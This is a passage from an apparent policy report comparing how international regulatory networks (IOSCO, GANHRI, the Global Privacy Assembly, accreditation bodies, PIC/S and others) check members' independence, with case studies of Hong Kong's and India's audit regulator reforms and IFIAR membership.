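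Regulators also assess themselves. For IOSCO's (2023) review of its first five principles, 55 members completed a questionnaire. A team drawn mostly from member authorities analysed the answers without site visits, gave no grades and did not try to verify every statement. It concluded that every participant except the Palestinian regulator appeared able to work without interference from commercial interests. This is weak evidence that the other 54 are independent of industry, since a captured regulator is unlikely to report its own capture.

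The review's findings on political independence are more convincing, because the team could cite particular laws. The law lets governments direct regulators in Hong Kong, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and India, although Hong Kong's government has never used this power and India's can use it only on questions of policy. In Singapore, a minister hears appeals against certain day-to-day decisions. Brazil's economy ministry can cut the regulator's budget at any time.

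The team looked less closely at how firms might gain influence through money. Many of the regulators live entirely or largely on fees from the firms they supervise, and the Indian regulator takes no government money, even for large unexpected costs. The review mainly assesses whether such income is stable and sufficient. It mentions that some countries govern these fees by statute, but treats this as outside the requirements of Principle 2. The PCAOB and IFIAR, by contrast, treat firms' ability to influence funding as a central concern.

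A regulator does not lose its membership because of a poor result. The 2023 review ended with recommendations for individual jurisdictions to consider. IOSCO's by-laws let the Presidents Committee suspend or exclude a member only for repeatedly failing to pay its contributions. IOSCO used other means to keep Russia's central bank out of all its meetings and processes after the invasion of Ukraine, but that had nothing to do with the bank's independence from firms.

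IOSCO's by-laws do not make independence a criterion for admission, though it might conceivably count when an authority applies. Applicants for membership give their own description, in IOSCO's *High Level Questionnaire*, of how far their regulatory system is consistent with the principles, and the Board then decides whether to admit them.

### Industry bodies as members

IOSCO also admits parts of the industry. Stock exchanges, clearing houses and self-regulatory organisations (industry bodies that police their own members) can join as affiliates. An affiliate needs the written endorsement of its country's ordinary member, if there is one. Affiliates have their own consultative committee and can hear reports at the Presidents Committee, but they cannot vote there.

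In a country with no government securities regulator, a self-regulatory body such as a stock exchange can become an ordinary member with a full vote. It loses that status when a government regulator from the same country becomes an ordinary member, but it can stay on as an affiliate under IOSCO's *Reformed By-Laws*. The by-laws do not require such a body to sign the MMoU, which is open only to governmental regulators. It could therefore vote on IOSCO's resolutions without having passed a test of its powers or independence. Probably few countries with a sizeable securities market lack a public regulator, so the rule may matter little in practice. Still, IFIAR would have to reject the equivalent body in its own field.

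The MMoU also lets signatories pass information from foreign regulators to self-regulatory organisations that help supervise trading. The signatory must first ensure that the organisation will keep the information confidential and will not use it "for competitive advantage". IOSCO thus manages the risk from industry involvement by restricting how industry bodies use information.

### What another network could borrow

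A network that wanted to test independence could keep most of IOSCO's procedure and change the questions. IOSCO asks for the legal provision behind each answer, so reviewers from another country can check the answer against the law. The network could ask which laws determine who appoints the regulator's board, who sets its budget and who can overturn its decisions, and which law bars people who work or recently worked for regulated firms from the board. The applicant's right to see and answer a draft report would matter even more, because a finding that firms control a regulator is more damaging than a finding that it lacks access to bank records.

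A list for authorities that have committed to change would also be useful, but the network would have to limit what these authorities could see in the meantime, because a regulator that firms control might leak information. A regulator that merely lacks the power to share information poses little danger to the others.

A network that screens for independence would find the clarity of IOSCO's standard harder to copy. It is usually clear from a law whether a regulator can demand bank records, but a test of independence needs thresholds, such as the length of a cooling-off period. With two levels of membership, like the two lists in IOSCO's enhanced agreement, the network could set a modest minimum for everyone and a stricter standard for members that exchange sensitive material.

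Neither kind of questionnaire can show how an authority behaves after admission. This is a smaller problem for IOSCO, because a regulator that asks for records and does not get them knows that something is wrong. But if a regulator quietly drops a case as a favour to a firm, its foreign counterparts may never find out.

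## Which other networks test independence, and how closely do they look?

Several other networks make independence a condition of membership, or of a higher status within the network, but most are mainly concerned with independence from government. They also differ in how closely they examine applicants. The privacy authorities' network can usually decide from a completed form, while accreditation bodies and medicines inspectors send teams to watch an applicant at work.

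A human rights commission investigates police forces, prisons and ministries, so the government is the party it oversees. Checking whether ministers control the commission is therefore much like IFIAR's check on whether audit firms control an audit regulator. Privacy authorities oversee both public bodies and companies, so they need independence from both.

### Human rights institutions

The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) is a network of public commissions and ombudsmen that promote and protect human rights in their own countries. It grades them against the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. The principles call for a broad mandate set out in law, a membership drawn from different parts of society, independence and adequate funding. GANHRI gives an A for full compliance and a B for partial compliance.

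According to the United Nations' *Activities of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions* (2024), an institution with an A may speak under any item on the UN Human Rights Council's agenda. It may also speak directly after its own government when the council adopts a review of the country's record.

Applicants send a statement of how they comply with the principles, their founding law, an outline of their staff and budget, and their latest annual report, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*. Officials from the UN human rights office summarise the file and add background on the country. Outsiders can also write in about an institution's performance, and between October 2022 and June 2024 they sent 97 submissions about 27 institutions. Reviewers can learn from these how independent an institution is in practice, which they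 can't learn from a statute. For example, a submission might report that a commission stayed silent after the police arrested journalists.

The reviewers are a subcommittee of four institutions that hold an A grade themselves, one from each of four regions. According to the Asia Pacific Forum's *GANHRI Sub-Committee on Accreditation Rules of Procedure*, they phone the applicant with questions and then try to agree on a grade. On the last day of the meeting, they review all their draft recommendations to make sure they have treated applicants alike. The applicant has 28 days to respond. GANHRI's 16-member Bureau then makes the final decision within another 21 days, and the subcommittee's report becomes public.

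Since 2023 the subcommittee has met for about 65 hours per session and reviewed about 19 institutions each time, an average of just under three and a half hours each. That is enough time to discuss a summary and question the applicant, but not to carry out an investigation. Only 25 institutions have served as reviewers since 1999, because members pay their own travel costs and work in English.

GANHRI repeats the review every five years for institutions with an A, and can open a special review sooner if an institution's circumstances change. GANHRI (2023) extended special reviews to institutions with a B and allowed the subcommittee to recommend removing an institution's status altogether.

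The Australian Human Rights Commission's case shows how repeated reviews can catch faulty appointments that a check of the statute alone might miss. The commission first received an A in 1999. In March 2022 the subcommittee put off renewing the grade because of how the government chose commissioners. According to the commission, three appointments over ten years had failed to meet the requirements. Its A was renewed in October 2023.

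By November 2024, 91 institutions had an A and 27 had a B, according to GANHRI (2024), so more than three-quarters of accredited institutions had the top grade. The reviewers may be lenient, or weak institutions may not apply or may improve before they do. New applicants don't pass automatically. Between October 2022 and June 2024, for example, the subcommittee recommended an A for Pakistan's institution and a B for those of Belgium and Türkiye, and found that the Dominican Republic's did not meet the minimum requirements.

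### Privacy authorities

The Global Privacy Assembly is the network of authorities that enforce data protection law. Its test of independence dates from 2001, when it was still a yearly conference. The International Conference of Data Protection Commissioners' *Criteria and Rules for Credentials Committee and the Accreditation Principles* (2001) define an authority as autonomous if it can act, in law and in practice, without asking anyone's permission, and as independent if it is free from political interference and can "withstand the influence of vested interests".

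The criteria list five typical guarantees:

- The head of the authority serves a fixed term.
- The government can remove the head only for inability to do the job, neglect of duty or serious misconduct.
- The authority can report directly to the head of government or the legislature, and can speak publicly.
- Its officials are immune from personal lawsuits over their official work.
- It can start investigations itself.

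Most of these protect an authority mainly from ministers, although immunity also helps against lawsuits by well-funded companies. None of them would stop a commissioner from owning shares in a company under investigation, or from joining that company immediately after leaving office. The criteria therefore mention vested interests but give reviewers little means of checking for them. IFIAR's 2013 indicators, by comparison, cover former practitioners and funding.

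The current test is just as general. Under the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Rules and Procedures* (2021), a member must be a public body with privacy as one of its main responsibilities, suitable legal powers, "appropriate autonomy and independence", and a law compatible with the main international agreements on privacy. Applicants tick boxes on the membership form (Global Privacy Assembly, 2025) to confirm, for example, that they are public bodies, and must keep their answers brief.

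Three members of the Global Privacy Assembly's Executive Committee assess each application. They can ask for more documents, but a correctly completed form is usually enough, according to the assembly's *Become a Member*. The full committee then makes a recommendation to the assembly's members, who decide at their annual closed session, normally by consensus.

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation of Data Protection Authority Checklist for the Credentials Sub-Group* (2017), a completed review of the body that supervises Interpol's files, gives an idea of how deep these assessments went at the time. It consists of yes-or-no questions with space for notes, and autonomy and independence share a single heading. The reviewers answered "no" when asked whether the body had wide-ranging functions, because it deals only with international police files.

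Members have nevertheless turned applicants away. The conference rejected a US application in Madrid in 2009. In Jerusalem in October 2010, it admitted the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also handles privacy cases, after deciding that it had the necessary authority and independence. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Live Coverage from Jerusalem* (2010) suggested that new FTC enforcement cases under a US-European data transfer agreement and closer work with European commissioners may have helped. Privacy Laws & Business' *International E-news* (2010) mentioned an FTC enquiry into privacy and further talks with the Europeans.

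These explanations concern the FTC's work and its relations with the voting members, not who could appoint or dismiss its leaders. If the enforcement cases persuaded members, they were sensibly judging the agency by its conduct, but if the talks did, the decision owed more to diplomacy than to independence. The two influences are hard to separate, and a criterion as loose as "appropriate" independence allows both.

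In a more recent case, members delayed admitting the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, which the Executive Committee had recommended in September 2025. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025), members raised concerns at the closed session about the authority's independence and autonomy. They gave the authority until the end of the year to send better documents and explain changes to its board and governance between 2021 and 2025. Morocco's privacy commission formally objected to the delay.

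The Executive Committee reviewed the new documents and sent members its report in March 2026. Members had two weeks to object, and none did. The assembly treated the Saudi authority as admitted on 9 April. An objection would have sent the case to the next closed session, in December 2026.

This process worked in that members questioned an application the committee had been ready to approve. But the second check was also done on paper, and silence counted as consent. An official who still had doubts would have had to object to a particular foreign authority, which would have harmed their own authority diplomatically, and the case might then have taken another eight months.

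The Global Privacy Assembly has no fixed date for rechecking members. It takes three members to request a review of another, up from one under the 2001 criteria. A member that thinks it no longer qualifies is supposed to report this, but a captured authority is unlikely to do so. The members, not the committee, decide the outcome of a review, according to the assembly's *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024).

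### A network with a lower tier for dependent bodies

The Network for Integrity brings together public bodies that oversee the ethics of politicians and officials. Its *Charter Amendment* defines independence as freedom from influence, direction or control by any public body that members oversee, including the executive. IFIAR's condition applies the same idea to auditors.

A full member must carry out its work "in complete independence" and take no instructions from the executive or the legislature, and it cannot be a court. A public body with a legal role in public ethics that does not meet the independence requirement can become an "adherent" member. Adherent members can attend and speak at plenary sessions, join working groups and get help from other members, but they cannot vote.

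Unlike IFIAR's Associate category, adherent membership addresses Slaughter's worry about withholding support from the officials who need it most. But adherent members hear much of what full members hear. That may be harmless in a network that mostly exchanges good practice, but it would be a problem in one that exchanged evidence about particular officials.

The check is light. An applicant sends its latest activity report and documents on its legal status. The network's secretariat writes a report on whether the applicant meets the criteria, the presidency approves the report, and the members vote electronically, by simple majority. Member institutions hold both the secretariat and the presidency, so there is no outside body like the UN human rights office to keep the decisions consistent.

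The Egmont Group is a network of financial intelligence units, which analyse banks' reports of suspicious payments. Its membership condition is narrower and concerns operational autonomy, meaning that a unit should be able to decide for itself what to analyse and which authorities to tell. The unit can be part of a ministry or central bank as long as its host does not make these decisions.

### Accreditation bodies and medicines inspectors

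The closest parallels to a test of independence from industry come from bodies that check technical work. To show that its products or management meet an international standard, a manufacturer can hire a certification body to check them. An accreditation body assesses whether the certification body is competent. At each step the party being checked usually pays the checker, so the checker has a financial reason to be lenient.

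Accreditation bodies deal with this partly by evaluating one another. The International Accreditation Forum's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) describes an arrangement under which members accept each other's accreditations. An accreditation body first joins the forum and commits to seeking a place in the arrangement, which it can sign only after passing a peer evaluation. It must then treat the other signatories' accreditations as equivalent in all respects to its own, and a team of peers re-evaluates it at regular intervals. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation developed a similar arrangement for bodies that accredit testing laboratories.

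Every accreditation body has to comply with an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, which contains a test of impartiality that the memorandum itself lacks. The standard requires an accreditation body to identify risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them. It may not offer the services that it accredits others to provide, or sell consultancy to the bodies it assesses.

Peer evaluators visit the accreditation body and watch its assessors at work. If one certification company provided 40 percent of the body's income, its founding statute would not show this, and its written policy on impartiality might be excellent. But evaluators with access to the accounts could see the dependence, and they could compare the body's findings against that company with its findings against smaller ones. They could also ask assessors whether managers had ever changed a report after a complaint.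 These checks would give much better evidence of actual independence than IFIAR's reviewers could get by counting board seats.

Peer evaluation has limits. Staff know when they are being watched and are likely to behave better than usual. The evaluators come from bodies that get their income in the same way, so they may regard as normal some arrangements that an outsider would question. They also know that their own employer will be evaluated in turn, which creates the fear of mutual censure that Slaughter described among regulators.

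Accreditation is a useful precedent for AI institutes because most institutes test models and do not license anyone. Like them, an accreditation body depends on the quality of its judgements. If it is too lenient with a client, its accreditation misleads everyone who relies on it, even though the body has not misused any legal power. An independence test for such bodies therefore has to look at who pays for the work, what else the body sells to the client, and who can change a finding.

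The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members inspect factories that make medicines, uses a similar method. It reviews an applicant's laws, procedures and quality system on paper, then sends inspectors from member authorities to visit the applicant and observe its inspections. The assessment includes rules on inspectors' conflicts of interest, but it covers much more than independence, such as training and the conduct of inspections. PIC/S also reassesses existing members.

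Like IFIAR's Core Principles, these rules apply to individual inspectors, whom a test of the governing body would miss. But a strict code for inspectors does little if the authority's head can overrule them as a favour to a manufacturer, so a network testing independence from companies would need to check both the inspectors and the authority's leadership.

### How the networks compare

| Network | Independence from whom | Evidence | Site visit | Re-check | Who decides |
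|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANHRI | Mainly government | Law, budget, annual report, outside submissions, phone interview | No | Every five years for A status, or after a change in circumstances | Bureau, on a peer subcommittee's advice |
| Global Privacy Assembly | Government and "vested interests" | Form, with further documents if needed | No | Only on request | Members, on the Executive Committee's advice |
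| Network for Integrity (full members) | Public bodies that members oversee | Legal documents and activity report | No | None scheduled | Members, by majority vote |
| International Accreditation Forum (recognition arrangement) | Clients and other commercial interests | Peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011 | Yes | Regular | Peer accreditation bodies |
| PIC/S | Manufacturers, through conflict-of-interest rules | Documents and observed inspections | Yes | Periodic | Committee of member authorities |

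How closely a network checks applicants seems to depend on what its members do with each other's work. Accreditation bodies have to accept one another's judgements, and medicines inspectorates can use each other's inspections instead of repeating them, so both have a strong reason to find out how an applicant works. A privacy authority that joins the Global Privacy Assembly mainly gains a place at meetings and, in some cases, a vote, so a mistaken admission does less harm to the other members. GANHRI falls in between. Its members don't rely on each other's findings, but A status brings speaking rights at the United Nations, and the UN human rights office helps to run the review.

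A network that shares confidential information does not necessarily test its members' independence from industry. By January 2026, 90 authorities had signed the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' agreement for exchanging information about insurers (IAIS 2007, later revised). Its admission procedure closely resembles IOSCO's. Applicants submit their laws in English and sign a statement that they will protect the information they receive. Officials from other members check whether the applicant can obtain information, share it and keep it secret, but not whether insurers have a say in who runs the authority.

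The difference makes some sense. Bank statements and insurers' accounts contain the same figures whoever obtains them, so the authority receiving them mainly needs to know that the other authority can get them and will keep the request secret. But an inspection report depends on the inspector's willingness to look for problems and write them down.

This pattern is based on only a handful of networks, and cost may explain part of it. Site visits require travel, translators and experienced staff, which a network of small authorities may not be able to afford. GANHRI struggles to find reviewers even though it conducts its reviews by phone.

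The IAIS agreement has one safeguard against captured authorities. The association can exclude a signatory that abuses the agreement for its own purposes or a third party's. It could therefore exclude a supervisor that passed a foreign request to the insurer concerned, but only if the other supervisors found out.

### Companies at the table

Some networks have excluded companies from their meetings. Insurance companies, consultants and others could pay an annual fee to attend IAIS meetings as observers until the association ended observer status at the start of 2015. It now gets outside views through consultations and hearings.

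From 1992, medical device regulators and manufacturers developed guidance together in the Global Harmonization Task Force. In 2011 regulators founded the International Medical Device Regulators Forum to take over this work, and only regulators sit on its management committee. Manufacturers still contribute to some of its work, which is presumably why the OECD describes it as a partnership with industry.

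The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes technical guidelines on how to test medicines and show that they are safe. Pharmaceutical industry associations helped to found it in 1990 and are still members with seats in its assembly, although only regulators adopt the finished guidelines. Similarly, the International Accreditation Forum tests the impartiality of accreditation bodies but also admits associations of the businesses that those bodies assess, which issue accredited certificates.

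Industry's presence is easier to defend in a body that writes guidelines than in one where regulators discuss unpublished findings about particular firms. Drug companies run most of the trials that the guidelines govern, so they know which requirements are impractical, and outsiders can read and criticise the drafts. The companies still have an interest in cheaper tests, and their expertise makes it hard for regulators to tell a practical objection from a self-interested one. When regulators discuss unpublished findings, outsiders have no draft to check, and a firm in the room could learn what inspectors plan to look at next.

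## Do governments change their laws in order to join?

Hong Kong and India both took audit regulation away from a professional institute after officials complained that the old system kept them out of IFIAR, as supporters of a membership condition would hope. But India created its independent authority twelve years after IFIAR's founding, and Hong Kong has rewritten its law twice and still not joined. Both governments also had other reasons to act. IOSCO's record covers many more jurisdictions, and IOSCO itself penalised members that did not sign its agreement.

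### Hong Kong's two bodies

For years the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants (HKICPA), a professional body with statutory powers, registered, inspected and disciplined the city's auditors. According to its *Timeline of auditor regulation development in Hong Kong*, the institute accepted some outside control in 2004, when a law put four government appointees on its council and gave people from outside the profession a majority on the committees that investigated and disciplined accountants. It also proposed a separate Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which began investigating suspected irregularities in listed companies' audits in July 2007.

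IFIAR requires a single regulator that is both independent and able to inspect audit firms. Hong Kong then had two bodies, each meeting only one of these requirements. In June 2014 the government opened a public consultation on reform and acknowledged that the regime did not meet IFIAR's admission requirements. According to a law firm's summary, Charltons' *FSTB Consults on Increasing Independence of Regulatory Regime for Listed Entity Auditors* (2014), the government said that staying outside IFIAR left Hong Kong with no say in its discussions and made Hong Kong's regulators less able to co-operate with foreign ones.

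The government proposed to give the FRC the power to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The institute would keep the register and continue to set auditing standards and training requirements, but the FRC would oversee this work and could give the institute written directions.

IFIAR's conditions influenced the wording of the plan. The inspection condition refers to public interest entities, so the government proposed defining that term in the new law as listed entities to help Hong Kong qualify. It put the definition in the main statute, where only a new bill could change it, to reassure auditors who feared a wider regime.

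### The European test

The European Commission has its own test of foreign audit regulators. When a company from outside the European Economic Area lists on a regulated market inside it, the company's auditor must generally register there and can face inspection by a European regulator. If the Commission recognises the foreign system as equivalent, European countries may waive these requirements. Recognition saves audit firms trouble and expense, which gives the profession a reason to want it. The Hong Kong institute supported seeking recognition, provided that the new regime did not disturb existing systems unnecessarily.

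The institute's timeline gives two outside pressures for the reform work that began in 2012: the Commission had warned that it might stop recognising Hong Kong's system, and the IMF had expressed concern about the system's lack of independence. The timeline does not mention IFIAR. In 2018 the trade journal International Accounting Bulletin quoted Paul Gillis, a professor at Peking University, who dated the process from 2014 and said that the European Union had by then withdrawn its recognition. Whichever account is right, the FRC's *Update on Independent Audit Oversight* (2016) did not list Hong Kong among the recognised jurisdictions.

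The accounting firm Deloitte wrote that study for the FRC and compared the two tests. IFIAR required a regulator to be governed mainly by non-practitioners. Since June 2016, European rules had required it to be governed only by non-practitioners, meaning people who for at least three years had not carried out statutory audits, held voting rights in an audit firm, helped to run one or worked for one. The European rules also required a three-year cooling-off period for inspectors and a review of each firm at least every six years, while IFIAR specified neither.

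Deloitte concluded that the government's plan met IFIAR's requirement on governance but not Europe's, because it did not prevent a practitioner from being appointed to the FRC's council. Laura He reported in *Hong Kong’s new audit regulator should exclude industry practitioners for international recognition* that the FRC's chairman, John Poon, presented the study in October 2016 and said a council without practitioners would make Hong Kong eligible for both IFIAR membership and European recognition. This was true, but only Europe required the complete exclusion. Official statements that credit "international standards" or IFIAR with a reform are therefore poor evidence of which body's rules prompted it.

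Deloitte's network includes firms that audit listed companies, so part of the industry the FRC hoped to inspect was advising it on its own independence. This does not seem to have made the advice worse, since Deloitte pointed out the stricter European rule and the gap in the plan.

### The fight over money

The government introduced its bill in January 2018. James Lau, the secretary for financial services, said the new regime would make Hong Kong eligible to join IFIAR, but also called the reform crucial to the city's status as a financial centre. The South China Morning Post's *With an eye on global technology IPOs* linked the bill to competition with New York for technology listings. The stock exchange was changing its rules at the same time to admit biotech firms without revenue and companies with two classes of shares.

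The institute publicly supported an independent regulator but objected to the proposed budget of HK$90 million a year, about three times the existing level. It called the figure very high "judging from our own experience". Some of its member firms also feared that the maximum fine of HK$10 million would be too heavy for small practices. Gillis thought the budget was far too small, since Canada's audit regulator spent the equivalent of HK$104 million on a market half the size. He also wrote that most of the profession supported the bill in public but resisted it in private, which he thought explained why it had taken so long. More than two and a half years passed between the end of the consultation and the bill.

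The budget mattered because a regulator with an independent board can still lack the money to inspect properly. The FRC had spent only HK$35.2 million in 2018 (Legislative Council, 2019), and the South China Morning Post reported that even the larger budget was the smallest of any regulator in Hong Kong.

In its 2014 consultation, the government proposed to fund the FRC through equal levies on listed companies, share trading and the auditors of listed companies. It presented this as a way to keep the FRC independent of the government. Deloitte did not think auditors would gain undue influence by paying the levy, because the law would oblige them to pay it. The government's *Draft Committee Stage Amendments* (2018), which addressed points that stakeholders had raised, revised the basis for calculating the levy on auditors.

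The government provided HK$400 million in seed money, and the three-way levy system took effect later, on 1 January 2022. Each investor paid 0.00015 percent of the value of a trade, or HK$1.50 on HK$1 million of shares, while listed companies paid 4.2 percent of their annual listing fee, according to the South China Morning Post.

Legislators passed the bill on 30 January 2019, and it took effect that October. The FRC could now inspect and discipline the auditors of listed entities as well as investigate them (FRC, 2019). A second law, passed in October 2021, extended its role to the whole profession by letting it issue accountants' practising certificates and register their firms, as the government described in *Accounting body to add functions* (2021). When that law took effect in October 2022, the FRC became the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council (AFRC).

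### Eligible but still outside

Hong Kong has not joined IFIAR. In June 2026 the legislator Webster Ng asked whether the AFRC had applied and, if not, why. The Hong Kong Government replied in writing (*LCQ10*) that the AFRC had not applied since the 2022 reform and had not sought European recognition either. The reply does not cover 2019 to 2022. Ng also asked whether the AFRC met IFIAR's core requirements, and the government answered only that the AFRC's functions and powers were comparable to those of regulators elsewhere.

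The government explained that the AFRC had focused on audit quality at home, support for the profession and co-operation with mainland China's finance ministry. Twelve years earlier, the government had described non-membership as a handicap, but it now said the regime's credibility "should not depend on membership of any particular international or regional organisation".

The mainland's importance to the stock market probably explains part of this change. Most companies listed in Hong Kong come from the mainland, and Zou (2022) reported that the regulator needed frequent access to audit working papers and had made co-operation with mainland authorities a priority. Mainland China does not belong to IFIAR, so membership would do little to help the regulator obtain those papers. The regulator did join another network, IOSCO, as an affiliate member in July 2021 (FRC, 2021). IOSCO does not test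 affiliates' independence.

IFIAR membership was probably not the Hong Kong government's main goal, since it spent years passing the necessary laws and then did not apply. Officials may have used IFIAR as a respectable argument for changes they wanted anyway, or they may have wanted to join in 2014 and lost interest as the mainland grew more important to their work. Their public statements fit both explanations. European recognition does not look like a lasting goal either, since Hong Kong has not pursued it under the new regime.

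IFIAR still influenced the law. The government used IFIAR's criteria to identify flaws in the old system and to help define which audits the new regulator would cover. A network that publishes clear conditions can provide a template for reform even in places that never join, but it cannot check the result there.

### India's long delay

The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India regulated its own members under a 1949 law. In 2010 a parliamentary committee called for an independent regime, and the Companies Act of 2013 provided for a National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA). But the government took about five years to bring that provision into force. The institute objected to the plan, but a committee reviewing the Act in 2016 considered and rejected its objections.

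The Ministry of Corporate Affairs then made its case to the parliamentary finance committee, which reported in December 2016. The ministry cited IFIAR's growth from 18 jurisdictions to 51 as evidence that independent audit regulators were spreading. It said that IFIAR had not recognised the institute's system of oversight as independent and that India had no representative there. It also predicted that international forums would recognise the new authority once it was working. Mehta (2024) quotes this submission at length in *Legal Opinion*. He is India's solicitor general and wrote the opinion at the authority's request, so his selection of documents favours the reform.

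The appeal to IFIAR was one of at least fourteen numbered points, and the ministry wrote much more about the institute's record on discipline. The institute had dealt with 1,972 cases and closed 1,226 at the first stage. Only 14 had ended in a penalty of a year or more. According to the ministry, only the case of Satyam, a computer services company with a notorious accounting fraud, had brought a permanent penalty. In November 2015 the ministry had also asked the institute to examine the auditors of 132 listed companies whose shares the securities regulator had suspended after abnormal price rises. Despite several reminders, the institute had not taken even preliminary action.

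Other parts of the state wanted the authority too. The finance ministry and the head of the securities regulator had written in favour of it. In a 2018 judgment on multinational accounting firms, the Supreme Court said that accounting firms "could not be left to self-regulate themselves" and suggested that India might need a body like the PCAOB. When the cabinet approved the NFRA, it cited accounting scandals around the world, the prospect of more investment and the benefit of meeting international practices. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Establishment of National Financial Reporting Authority*, which announced the decision, does not mention IFIAR.

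The NFRA was formed on 1 October 2018, and IFIAR had admitted it by October 2024. IFIAR requires full members to carry out recurring inspections, and a new authority needs time to start them, which may explain some of the gap.

The legal change would probably have happened without IFIAR. India had been outside the network since 2006, and its exclusion had not been enough to make the government act. But the ministry could answer the institute's claim to be a proper regulator by pointing to IFIAR's judgement, which came from foreign professionals with no stake in the domestic quarrel. This modest effect may help a reforming ministry that faces a well-organised profession.

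### The institute keeps three seats

The reform left the Indian institute with considerable influence. It still regulates the auditors of smaller companies and advises the NFRA on standards. Its president and the chairs of its two standards boards sit on the NFRA.

In November 2024 these three opposed four proposals to bring Indian auditing rules closer to international ones. One concerned audits of corporate groups, where the main auditor relies on the subsidiaries' auditors. According to The Corner Office Journal's *India Audit Regulator Recommends Revision In Quality & Auditing Standards* (2024), the other eight members present voted in favour: the NFRA's chair and two full-time members, two independent experts, and representatives of the state auditor, the central bank and the securities regulator. The NFRA then sent the proposals to the government, which makes the final decision.

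This vote is some evidence that a rule requiring a majority of non-practitioners can work, at least when the majority includes experts from other public bodies. Officials from a central bank or a state audit office can judge an auditing standard without relying on the insiders' expertise. But a single public vote does not show how much the institute influences matters before they reach the board. If the institute's representatives are practising auditors, the NFRA would also fail the European rule barring practitioners from governance.

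### How IOSCO raised the cost of staying out

Securities regulators that wanted to sign IOSCO's MMoU often needed new laws. By September 2013, 97 of the 125 eligible members had signed. Of the 28 that had not, 23 had formally committed to seeking the necessary changes, and IOSCO decided to put more pressure on all 28.

Global Custodian reported that from 20 September 2013, members that had not signed could no longer nominate anyone for leadership positions. IOSCO would ask those already in such positions to step down on 31 March 2014, suspend non-signatories from its policy committees on 30 June and suspend their voting rights on 30 September. These members would stay in IOSCO but gradually lose most of their influence over it.

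IOSCO also urged governments and parliaments to support regulators that needed new powers, and suggested that members take precautions when they licensed or supervised firms linked to non-signatory jurisdictions. Hong Kong's securities regulator already expected foreign companies seeking to list there to be incorporated in places with reasonable arrangements for regulatory co-operation. Measures like these may work better than the loss of a vote. A finance minister who doesn't care whether the country's regulator sits on an IOSCO committee is still likely to listen when local companies complain that they can't list abroad.

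Eleven authorities, including those of Andorra, Vietnam, Malawi and Qatar, had signed in the about sixteen months before the resolution took effect. The number of signatories rose by 32 between September 2013 and May 2022, to 129. Only 28 members had yet to sign in September 2013, so at least four of the new signatories came from outside that group and were probably new members.

The average pace therefore fell from about eight signatures a year before the measures to fewer than four a year afterwards. The measures may still have worked, because the authorities that could sign most easily had already done so, and those that remained often depended on slow parliaments. A better test would compare the date of each signature with IOSCO's four deadlines. If many members signed shortly before they were due to lose their votes, the threat probably influenced them.

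The agreement had also become more useful. Authorities made 520 requests for assistance under it in 2006 and 2,374 in 2012. Some governments may have changed their laws to get this assistance, and would have done so even without any threat to their position in IOSCO. That would still be an effect of the network, but it would support offering members something valuable rather than punishing those that stay out.

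IOSCO could also take away something its members already had, which IFIAR could not do in Hong Kong and India. Nigeria likewise reformed its law after a network suspended it. Governments that have managed without membership for years have less reason to change their laws quickly.

### What would separate membership from other causes

The 18 jurisdictions that founded IFIAR already had their own audit regulators, so membership cannot explain why they created those regulators. Governments that reformed later also knew about Enron and wanted foreign investors, so they would have had reasons to act even without IFIAR.

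The effect of European recognition is particularly hard to separate from that of IFIAR membership, because the two tests overlap and mostly the same jurisdictions pass both. In Deloitte's 2016 lists, 16 of the 19 non-European Union jurisdictions with European recognition also belonged to IFIAR. The more informative cases are Botswana, Egypt and Sri Lanka, which were IFIAR members without European recognition. If their governments wrote IFIAR's criteria into law and had little interest in the European test, the prospect of joining IFIAR would explain more of the change. To find out, a researcher would need the drafts of the laws and the ministries' advice, and would have to check whether the regulators applied to IFIAR soon after the laws took effect.

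It would also help to compare jurisdictions that had similar scandals and wanted foreign listings equally, but stood to gain different amounts from joining. The two cases cannot provide that comparison. They were chosen because officials mentioned IFIAR, which leaves out governments that heard the same argument and did nothing, and governments that reformed without mentioning the network.

Mainland China, Guernsey and the Isle of Man had European recognition in 2016 but were not in IFIAR, and IFIAR still does not list any of them. Mainland China's audit regulators are the finance ministry and the securities commission, according to the AFRC's *Global Developments in Audit Regulation* (2025), and both have suspended auditors' licences for serious misconduct. IFIAR admits government ministries, so these bodies could probably show that they are independent of the profession. Mainland China's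 absence therefore does not necessarily mean that it refused to give up control of audit regulation in order to join.

The obstacle may instead be information sharing. For years, Chinese audit firms could not give their working papers to American inspectors, and a government that restricts access to such files has less use for a network of inspectors. China had also obtained European recognition without joining IFIAR, so its companies' auditors could already benefit from lighter requirements in Europe.

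## What do members do differently once they have passed?

A regulator with strong legal guarantees of independence is not much more likely than others to behave independently. Most of the research behind this finding concerns independence from politicians, so it is only indirect evidence about independence from industry. Two cases from audit regulation are more directly relevant. Greece set up an audit oversight board that did very little. The PCAOB easily meets IFIAR's indicators, yet members of its staff told an audit firm which of the firm's audits the PCAOB was about to inspect.

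### How researchers score independence

Researchers score a regulator's formal independence by reading the law that governs it and giving marks for each protection the law contains. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) compares 17 countries and seven sectors, including energy and food safety. A regulator scores higher on its index if the regulator's head serves a long, non-renewable term and is hard to dismiss, if politicians cannot overturn its decisions, and if it controls its own budget and staff. The index gives equal weight to five groups of these features, a choice that Gilardi and Maggetti concede is somewhat arbitrary.

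*Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* instead estimates the weights from data on 175 agencies. It treats independence as a hidden trait that each legal rule reveals more or less clearly, much as exam questions reveal a student's ability. In the version that Hanretty and Koop (2012) used in *Shall the law set them free?*, rules on whether the agency's head may hold other public posts are among the most informative. The source of the agency's funding adds very little information, and Hanretty and Koop dropped the method of appointing the head because it fitted the model so badly. These weights concern distance from politicians, so a network should not conclude from them that it can ignore appointments and funding. If an accountants' institute appointed an audit authority's board, that would still be a warning sign.

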